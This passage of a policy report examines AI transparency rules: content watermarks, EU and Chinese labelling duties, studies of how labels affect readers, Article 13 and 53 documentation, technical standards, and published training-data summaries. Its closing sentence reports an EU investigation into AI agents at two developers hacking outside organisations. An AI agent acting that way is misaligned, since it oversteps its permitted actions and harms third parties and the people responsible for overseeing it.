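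A more lasting problem is that people can misinterpret a mark. The watermark can indicate that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited somebody else's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could give them an AI signature. Anthropic answers that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. But a translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, so a reader could mistake a translated human article for a machine-written one. The Commission exempts translations, so the law does not require Anthropic to mark them.

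The lack of a mark is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's text might show none, including heavy editing, a very short passage or a model that did not yet support marking. Another company's model would use a different key, so Claude's detector could not recognise its text. Anthropic has also limited its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, journalists and researchers, so ordinary readers cannot yet check a paragraph for Claude's watermark, though they can check a file for its metadata.

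### Signed metadata and China's labelling rules

For files such as images, Anthropic uses C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard attaches a "manifest", which contains a short digital fingerprint of the file's contents and statements about how the file was made or edited. The company behind the software signs the manifest cryptographically. Anyone with a C2PA reader can recalculate the fingerprint, which will no longer match if the file's contents have changed, and check the signature, which will fail if the statements have been altered.

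Camera makers also use C2PA, so it can support a claim that a photograph is genuine as well as reveal that an image came from AI. But a valid signature shows only who vouched for the statements, and the signer could be wrong or lying. Anyone can also remove the manifest, for example by taking a screenshot, so the EU code combines metadata with a watermark.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, also combine visible and hidden labels. Companies that offer AI services must put visible or audible labels on content that might confuse the public, and must add hidden labels to file metadata. These hidden labels must include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. In the EU code, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage companies to record the AI provider's name.

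Chinese platforms must also check for these labels. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares the use of AI, and as suspected to be AI-generated when the platform only detects signs of AI. The AI Act places no such duty on platforms that only distribute other people's content. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires the largest platforms to manage risks.

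In China, a user can ask a provider for content without a visible label. The provider must then set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records make it easier to trace fraudsters, but they could also help the authorities find satirists. The EU gives more weight to privacy on this point. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about who created a piece of content for the purpose of marking it.

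### What labels do to readers

Labels can change what people believe in ways lawmakers don't intend. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, which suggests that the EU's separate icons for generated and modified content could help.

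That scepticism is more useful when AI images are misleading. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed such images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims that came with the images, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the posts.

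Labelling a political argument as AI-generated may not change how people respond to it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an AI expert wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. Participants may have judged the arguments on their merits rather than by who wrote them.

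Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people or organisations that disclosed their use of AI than in those that did not. Trust fell by about 16% among students whose professor admitted grading with AI, and by about 20% among clients of a graphic designer. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and wording the disclosure in several different ways did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

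This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI if they are unlikely to be caught. If, for example, a designer loses 10 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 20 by being exposed, hiding it loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A labelling duty without reliable detection therefore penalises honest people more than dishonest ones. Watermarks and fines can increase the expected penalty for concealment, though a designer who rewrites the text thoroughly may escape both.

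These were mostly survey experiments in which people saw a few examples and knew they were in a study. They did not test the EU icons in everyday use, where people might start to ignore a label they see hundreds of times a week. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, readers will make uninformed snap judgements about disclosed AI use. The headline experiments support that concern, but the study of political messages suggests that readers do not always react so strongly.

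### Who answers for labelled content

Most labels identify the kind of content but not who is responsible for it. If a fake video shows a mayor taking a bribe, an "AI generated" icon warns viewers that it may not be genuine, but the mayor still needs to know who made and published it. The signed metadata may identify the company whose software produced the video, but that company did not choose what the video shows. Similarly, Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation.

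Under the EU's rule on public-interest text, a reader harmed by an AI-generated article may find it easier to identify whom to complain to if the article is unlabelled. The European Commission says that a publisher relying on the exemption from labelling for reviewed text should make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Signatories of the code that are not media companies commit to do the same. A publisher that releases unreviewed AI text must label it, but Article 50 does not require the label to name anyone.

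The Commission says that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This comes closer to what accountability needs because it identifies the actor in Bovens's sense. If an agent rejected a job candidate by email, the candidate would know which employer to question, although the notice would not give the reasons for the rejection or oblige the employer to reply.

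Marks can also help a regulator enforce the duty to label. A watermark in a realistic political video with no visible label is evidence that somebody may have broken Article 50(4). An investigator must still find the deployer and rule out an exemption, such as purely personal use. The watermark can lead to the AI provider, whose account records might identify the customer, but only if the provider has kept them and the investigator has the legal power to obtain them.

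## Documentation passed from developers to the organisations that use AI

A job candidate can learn from a notice that AI was involved in a hiring decision. The employer has to answer for that decision, so it needs to know far more about the screening tool. If a court asks why the employer trusted the scores, repeating the supplier's assurance that they were accurate is a poor answer. The employer can give a better one only if the supplier has explained how it tested the tool, whose CVs it used, and where the tool goes wrong.

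An employer can't discover most of this for itself. It learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so it can't tell from its records how many good candidates the tool turned away. A small employer may also have too few applicants to notice a pattern. The developer can test the tool before selling it, for instance by comparing its assessments with those of experienced recruiters who read the same CVs.

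A true figure can mislead if it is too general. Suppose the developer tests the tool on 1,000 CVs, 900 from people with continuous careers and 100 from people with a long gap. The tool agrees with the recruiters on 828 of the 900, or 92%, but on only 70 of the 100, or 70%. Overall it agrees on 898 of the 1,000, so the developer can truthfully advertise "90% accuracy". An employer that knew only this figure would have no reason to recheck the scores of applicants with long gaps, such as parents returning to work.

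With both figures, the employer could have a recruiter read those CVs regardless of score. If it did nothing, a regulator could ask why it had ignored a written warning. If the developer knew about the 70% figure and left it out of the documentation, the employer would have a much stronger case for blaming the developer.

### Instructions for use under Article 13

Article 13 of the AI Act will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover at least:

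- the provider's name and contact details, and the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, with any circumstances that could change them
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- where applicable, any features that help to explain the output, and guidance on interpreting it
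- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people, and details of the input or training data
- changes to the system that the provider has already planned
- measures for human oversight
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

The words "when appropriate" leave room for dispute over whether a provider must report performance by group, which matters most in the hiring example. The provider decides first, although a regulator can later disagree. If the provider of a tool that scores job applicants has these figures, it is hard to see how leaving them out could be appropriate. The 70% figure is based on only 100 CVs, which gives it a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so an employer should treat it as a serious warning but not as an exact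 rate.

These instructions determine much of what the employer is accountable for. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A developer could try to protect itself with demanding instructions, such as "a recruiter must read every CV in full", which an employer that bought the tool to save time would probably break. The Act limits this tactic by requiring providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so they cannot substitute a warning for a fix they could reasonably have made.

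An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If it ranks applicants with a general chatbot that was not sold for hiring, it may have changed the system's purpose and made it high-risk. The employer would then take on the provider's duties, including providing instructions for use, with much less information than the chatbot's developer has.

Article 13 serves deployers, not the people a system affects. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) follows the article through the drafts of the Act. The November 2022 version added more specific instructions for use and measures of how a system behaves for certain groups, which would help an employer. But the paper concludes that the amendments as a whole weakened explainability, because they shifted the emphasis from explanations that end users could demand to tracing and overseeing systems. Legislators later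 added a separate right to an explanation for affected people, so this criticism applies more to Article 13 than to the Act as a whole.

### Information about general-purpose models

A developer that builds a screening tool on another company's language model did not choose the model's training data and may not know when the model changes. Article 53 therefore requires the model's provider to give such developers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, more than two years before employers can rely on Article 13. Enforcement against model providers began in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

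Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information that providers of general-purpose AI models must give to developers who build those models into their own systems. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. Providers must also tell developers what they need to integrate the model, where the training data came from and how it was curated. Providers may protect their trade secrets. Article 53 separately requires them to publish a summary of the training content and to keep a fuller technical file for authorities.

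The authorities' file includes test results and methods for detecting bias, but Annex XII does not list either. A tool developer could argue that it needs some test results to understand the model's limitations, and the general wording of Article 53 supports that argument. The model provider may never have tested the model on CVs, in which case the tool developer would have to run its own tests anyway.

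The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, combines these lists into a single model documentation form. Boxes on the form show whether each item is for downstream developers, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. Authorities can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream developers receive only a range. Details of computing power and energy use are for authorities.

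Companies that sign the chapter must keep the form up to date, retain old versions for ten years after the model's release, and publish contact details for requests. If a downstream developer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory should normally provide it within 14 days. The old versions could be important in a dispute. For example, if an applicant complained in 2029 about a rejection in 2028, the tool developer could use them to establish which model produced the score and what its provider had disclosed at the time.

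The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from supplying documentation if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer that chooses an exempt model may have full access to its parameters and still know little about how it treats different applicants.

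The employer has no right under Article 53 to see any of these forms, so it depends on the tool developer to pass on what matters. A general description of a language model would be of little use to the employer. Knowing that the model was "trained on public web pages in 40 languages" helps only once the tool developer has found, for instance, that the tool scores translated CVs lower than the originals.

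### The ISO/IEC taxonomy

Developers could write such documents more easily, and employers could compare them, if everyone used the same headings. ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), provides such headings. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025), has the same text. The standard sorts information into four levels: the context in which people use a system, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. Each level contains "information elements", such as intended purposes or data provenance.

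A short extract for the CV-screening tool might look like this. The headings come from the standard, and the entries are invented.

| Level | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | The tool does the first sorting; recruiters decide whom to reject |
| System | Intended purposes | Ranking applications for office jobs, from CVs in English |
| System | Precluded uses | Rejecting anyone without human review |
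| System | Functional limitations | Tends to score people with career gaps too low |
| System | Verification and validation processes | Agreement with recruiters on 1,000 CVs: 92% for continuous careers, 70% for careers with a gap of over a year |
| System | Logging and storing | Each score, with its date and model version, kept for 12 months |
| Model | Dependence on other models | An outside company's language model, with a reference to its documentation |
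| Model | Features extracted from input data | Qualifications, skills, employment dates |
| Dataset | Data provenance | 60,000 past applications to 14 employers, with the outcomes |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | Past recruiters may have favoured continuous careers |

The employer needs the system rows to decide whether to buy the tool and which scores to check. An auditor could combine the model and dataset rows to suggest that the problem arose because the tool uses employment dates and learned from recruiters who may have disliked employment gaps. The standard has a chapter on stakeholders' needs and mentions supply-chain partners, customers, users, regulators and society at large.

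Its modular design suits long supply chains. The tool developer can refer to the language model's existing documentation instead of rewriting it, then add its own account of the finished tool. It can leave out the model provider's advice on unrelated uses, such as writing poetry or software.

But ISO/IEC 12792 classifies information without specifying how much of it anyone must disclose. An organisation can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of disclosing each element and choose the level of transparency it considers right. The standard allows for cases where source code may be proprietary, where a contract may prevent a company from naming a dataset's funder, and where publishing data labellers' pay could invade their privacy. These exceptions are sensible, but a developer could also replace the two figures in the validation row with "90% agreement" and still say that it had used the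 taxonomy. An employer that wants the separate figures has to ask for them in the contract, which the standard makes easier by giving both sides the same name for each element.

### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, the IEEE standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, that a tester can check. It has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification bodies, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. A system can therefore score well for one group and badly for another.

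For users, level 1 requires accessible information on how the system generally works, with examples of what it will do in typical situations. A good manual could be enough. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief explanation immediately. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a different situation. In the hiring example, a recruiter with a level 1 tool could read how it usually treats career gaps. With a level 3 tool, the recruiter could ask why it gave this candidate 43 points, and with a level 4 tool, the recruiter could also ask what the score would be without the gap.

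The IEEE standard's levels make transparency claims easier to check. A tester can find out whether a hiring tool has a level 3 function, whereas a general claim that the tool is transparent means little. IEEE does not decide which level the tool needs. That choice should follow from an ethical risk assessment, so a developer that underestimates the risks could settle for level 1. The higher levels also depend on explanation methods, which a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers. IEEE's drafters acknowledged that several of those levels required techniques that were not yet ready to use.

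### Where the European standards stand

Neither standard gives a developer legal certainty under the AI Act, because that requires a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on several requirements for high-risk systems. According to its *General FAQ*, these include record-keeping, human oversight, and transparency and information for users.

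The work has gone slowly. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, listed a single draft, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. The portal's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) records that the committee had divided the work into three drafts by July 2026. The table shows the position in autumn 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
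| EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Transparency taxonomy | Published in November 2025, not cited |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for AI providers | Cited in October 2026 |

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment until 7 October on the human oversight draft, published there as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The transparency draft is closest to Article 13. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector. Developers of hiring tools will therefore still have to work out for themselves which groups of applicants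 to report on once the draft is finished.

The Commission announced the citation of the quality management standard on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard was still the only harmonised one under the Act two days later, when the European Parliament updated its briefing. It can help developers show that their internal procedures meet the Act's requirements, but not that their instructions for use satisfy Article 13.

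The same briefing describes how late standards helped delay the high-risk rules. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The Digital Omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules, alongside the slow start of national authorities. Developers could have complied without the standards, but each would have had to decide what "appropriate" transparency meant and risk a regulator disagreeing.

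Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive, so finishing the standards would not remove her main objection. But her point about time also applies to the standards. Because the amended Act has fixed dates, the rules for hiring tools should start on time even if the transparency standard is late again.

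There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models either. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it points providers to the code of practice instead.

### The burden on small firms

There is little good evidence on how small firms cope with these documents, but the prices are easy to find. ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45-page transparency taxonomy, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft. A firm's total bill could grow, because in July 2026 the European committee had published 18 AI documents and was working on 35 more, though no company would need them all. Access to harmonised standards may become cheaper, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The ruling does not apply to other standards.

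Staff time is probably the larger cost, and small developers bear more of it per customer. If testing a tool and writing its documentation costs €50,000, a developer with 1,000 customers spends €50 per customer, while a start-up with ten spends €5,000. The start-up may also have less power to demand answers from the company that supplies its language model, so the minimum content in Annex XII matters more to it than to a large customer that can negotiate its own terms.

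The Digital Omnibus simplified some obligations for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes. The Act also lets small providers use a simplified form for the technical file that authorities may inspect, but Article 13 has no exemption for them. This protects employers and candidates, since an applicant can miss out on a job because of a career gap whether the tool came from a start-up or a multinational.

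### Criticism of governing by standards

Some researchers doubt that standards are the right way to govern transparency. In *Stabilizing Translucencies*, Högberg (2024) examined IEEE 7001, the public AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, and a British government standard for public bodies. She found that they largely present transparency as a simple transfer of information or a window onto the use of AI. In her view, this neglects who receives the information, what they can do with it, and how systems change with their data and surroundings.

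In the registers, for example, Amsterdam and Helsinki both had to describe the risks of their systems. Under matching headings, Amsterdam's entry on detecting fraud in holiday rentals dealt with the possible impact on alleged offenders, while Helsinki's entry on a maternity clinic chatbot dealt with personal data and whether people realised they were talking to a machine. A developer could similarly fill in every row of a template for its screening tool without mentioning returning parents.

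Högberg studied only four cases, two of which are registers rather than formal standards, and she analysed the documents without studying how people used them. Her criticism also applies to some texts more than others. IEEE 7001 distinguishes between audiences, as she acknowledges, and Article 13 requires information about maintenance and planned changes. But none of these texts can ensure that a busy recruiter reads the warning about career gaps or has the authority to overrule a score.

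She also warns that heavy reliance on standards hands rule-making to undemocratic processes. The conference paper *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* argues similarly and adds that corporate dominance of standards bodies sidelines civil society and can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own rules. The concern is stronger for transparency standards than for standards on plug shapes, because a committee's decision on whether developers must report accuracy by group affects how easily people can prove discrimination.

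Nannini and colleagues reviewed policies and standards in the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that vague ideas of explanation gave too much discretion to those who had to provide explanations. Such vagueness also lets companies engage in "ethics-washing", or claiming ethical principles without acting on them. Nannini and colleagues identified the lack of technical standards as part of the problem. Leaving standards out of the law would therefore not necessarily make the rules more democratic, because without a standard or a detailed statute, each developer would write its own rules.

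Those who run the standards system defend it mainly on procedural grounds. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the consultation on drafts as open to all national members and stakeholders. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, looked into a complaint about the openness of the process, the Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before citing it. A public authority therefore decides whether a standard gains legal effect. This is a real check, but the Commission is judging a text that others wrote, and it is under pressure to have something ready before the rules apply.

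That pressure has already changed the procedure. Under a measure that CEN and CENELEC called exceptional and temporary, a draft with enough support at the consultation stage can skip the final vote. The committee then addresses comments from the consultation only in the next version. If a group representing job applicants objected to a gap in the transparency standard, developers would still use the uncorrected text until that version came out.

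On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to be more open about the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding.

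## Public reporting by developers of general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models share most of their documentation only with the companies that build on the models and with the authorities. Journalists, authors, researchers and job candidates can read only what the provider publishes. Two schemes now push providers to publish more: a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7, and a compulsory summary of training data under the AI Act. Researchers at American universities have also scored the largest developers on how much they disclose. These scores roughly measure how much companies published before the EU could enforce its rules.

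### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in May 2023, and that December its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code encourages 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire to monitor how organisations apply the code. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections covering risk identification, risk management, information for downstream users, internal governance, marking of AI content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports.

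The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covers voluntary reports from 20 developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the announcement reprinted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Because the companies were describing their own practices, the OECD's analysis is better evidence of what they are willing to disclose than of how well their measures work.

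For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found the reports hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing how thoroughly two companies test might find a general policy in one report and a single model's test programme in the other.

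About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, sometimes in place of an answer. If a company edits or deletes a linked page, it becomes hard to establish what the company told the public in 2025.

The answers were also hard to verify. Many questions were yes-or-no, so a company could reply that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it keeps personal details out of training data. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans and pilots, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. For example, a company might report that experts attack its models before release, but not how often the attacks succeeded or whether the results had ever delayed a release.

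Some of the best-known model developers gave short answers that pointed to their own published documents, although they could have reported in the greatest detail. Smaller developers often wrote more fully about their technical strengths but said little about governance, perhaps because they had few formal procedures to describe.

Bogen and colleagues still consider the exercise useful. Filling in the questionnaire can help a company find gaps in its procedures and settle who is responsible for what, even if no outsider reads the result. The OECD publishes the report and readers can criticise it, but it has no forum in Bovens's sense, because no company has to answer readers' questions.

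The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting form on 28 May 2026. The new form is simpler and more structured, and it takes account of AI agents. It also distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, which should make similar organisations easier to compare. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's announcement mentions no independent check of the answers, so verification probably remains a problem. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

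### The summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

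Providers must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three parts, covering general information, data sources and data processing. The right-hand column below shows how OpenAI filled it in for its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Part of the form | What the provider must describe | OpenAI's answers |
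|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model, types of data, size of each type within a range | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| 2. Sources: public datasets | Names of large datasets, description of the rest | Common Crawl; the rest by type |
| 2. Sources: private datasets | Commercial licences and other private data | "Other" instead of yes or no on licences; unnamed partners |
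| 2. Sources: crawled websites | Crawler's name, collection period, most relevant domain names | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; types of site instead of domain names |
| 2. Sources: user data | Products that supplied it | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| 2. Sources: synthetic and other data | Models that generated it; any further sources | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models; material from hired professionals |
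| 3. Data processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Crawler designed to obey opt-outs; screening that "may include" several kinds of filter |

The size ranges are so wide that a provider that trained on 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 110 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this choice. Open Future had proposed a blueprint for the summary with precise figures for dataset size and composition.

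For a copyright holder, the names of training data sources matter more than their sizes. Suppose a small newspaper wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on its articles. The newspaper could search for its pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but OpenAI does not say which version to search. The form also calls for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists categories instead, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". The newspaper therefore learns only that OpenAI may have used its work.

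The crawler's name is more useful because the newspaper can use a robots.txt file to request that GPTBot not crawl its site, then check its server logs for visits. But the collection period begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so someone else presumably gathered the earliest material, and the form names no other crawler.

### Grading the first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these documents. It divides the form into 242 metrics, each covering a small item such as the provider's name or its contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. For example, three metrics with weights of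 3, 2 and 1 that score 0.5, 1 and 0 earn 1.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5 points out of 6, or 58%.

Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The calculation excludes fields that do not apply to a model.

In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, the researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They then searched more widely and found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft.

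| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Swiss summary followed the form closely and marked the sections that did not apply. SpeakLeash lost points because it referred readers to separate papers for some of its sources. Bria AI scored high partly because it had used only licensed data, for which the form requires relatively little detail.

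Microsoft's document left out whole sections. Under a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as a public summary under the Act, and because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, no summary is due until August 2027. The score of 33% is therefore weak evidence of how Microsoft would complete the form when the law required it.

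The method has limits even for the other four. One researcher scored each document and another then reviewed the scores with the first, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent evaluators would agree. The researchers also didn't compare the documents with the training data, so a provider that left out an embarrassing source could still score well if the rest of its summary was clear and looked complete.

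### What changed when the EU could enforce the duty

The large developers had disclosed a little about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, with a very brief description of its training data in the accompanying documentation, and that Google did much the same for Gemini 3. Both descriptions gave far less detail than the official form requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) argues that companies were presumably exploiting the one-year gap between the duty taking effect and the Commission being able to enforce it.

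More summaries appeared as that date approached. Maynard reports in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that by mid-2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each used the official form for at least one model, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for large companies is the same as under Article 50. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, the research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing, as it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

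By early December, AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six developers that had none in January. It also included 46 models that still seemed to need a summary, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. As in August, there were about two summaries for every missing one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one summary can cover several models and the researchers call their list of missing summaries preliminary.

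They had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. A selection shows the gap between small open projects and the best-known developers:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
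| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 earned a B+ or better for usefulness, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A grade of C does not prove a breach of the law, because the researchers deduct points for optional fields a provider leaves empty. But some of the faults they described in August concerned information the form explicitly requires. No provider had named the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version. Some wording was too vague to test, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

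The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even when those models differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies included developers that had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission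 can send another and then fine it for failing to reply.

This gives the summaries a forum that the Hiroshima reports lack, because the AI Office can question a provider and impose consequences. The office also offers channels for complaints, whistle-blowers and companies that build on the models. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that the office will not check the training data item by item. It can act on complaints and on alerts from its panel of independent scientists. No provider appears to have been fined over a summary as of early December 2026. The investigation that has attracted the most attention, described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns the hacking of outside organisations by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than training data.

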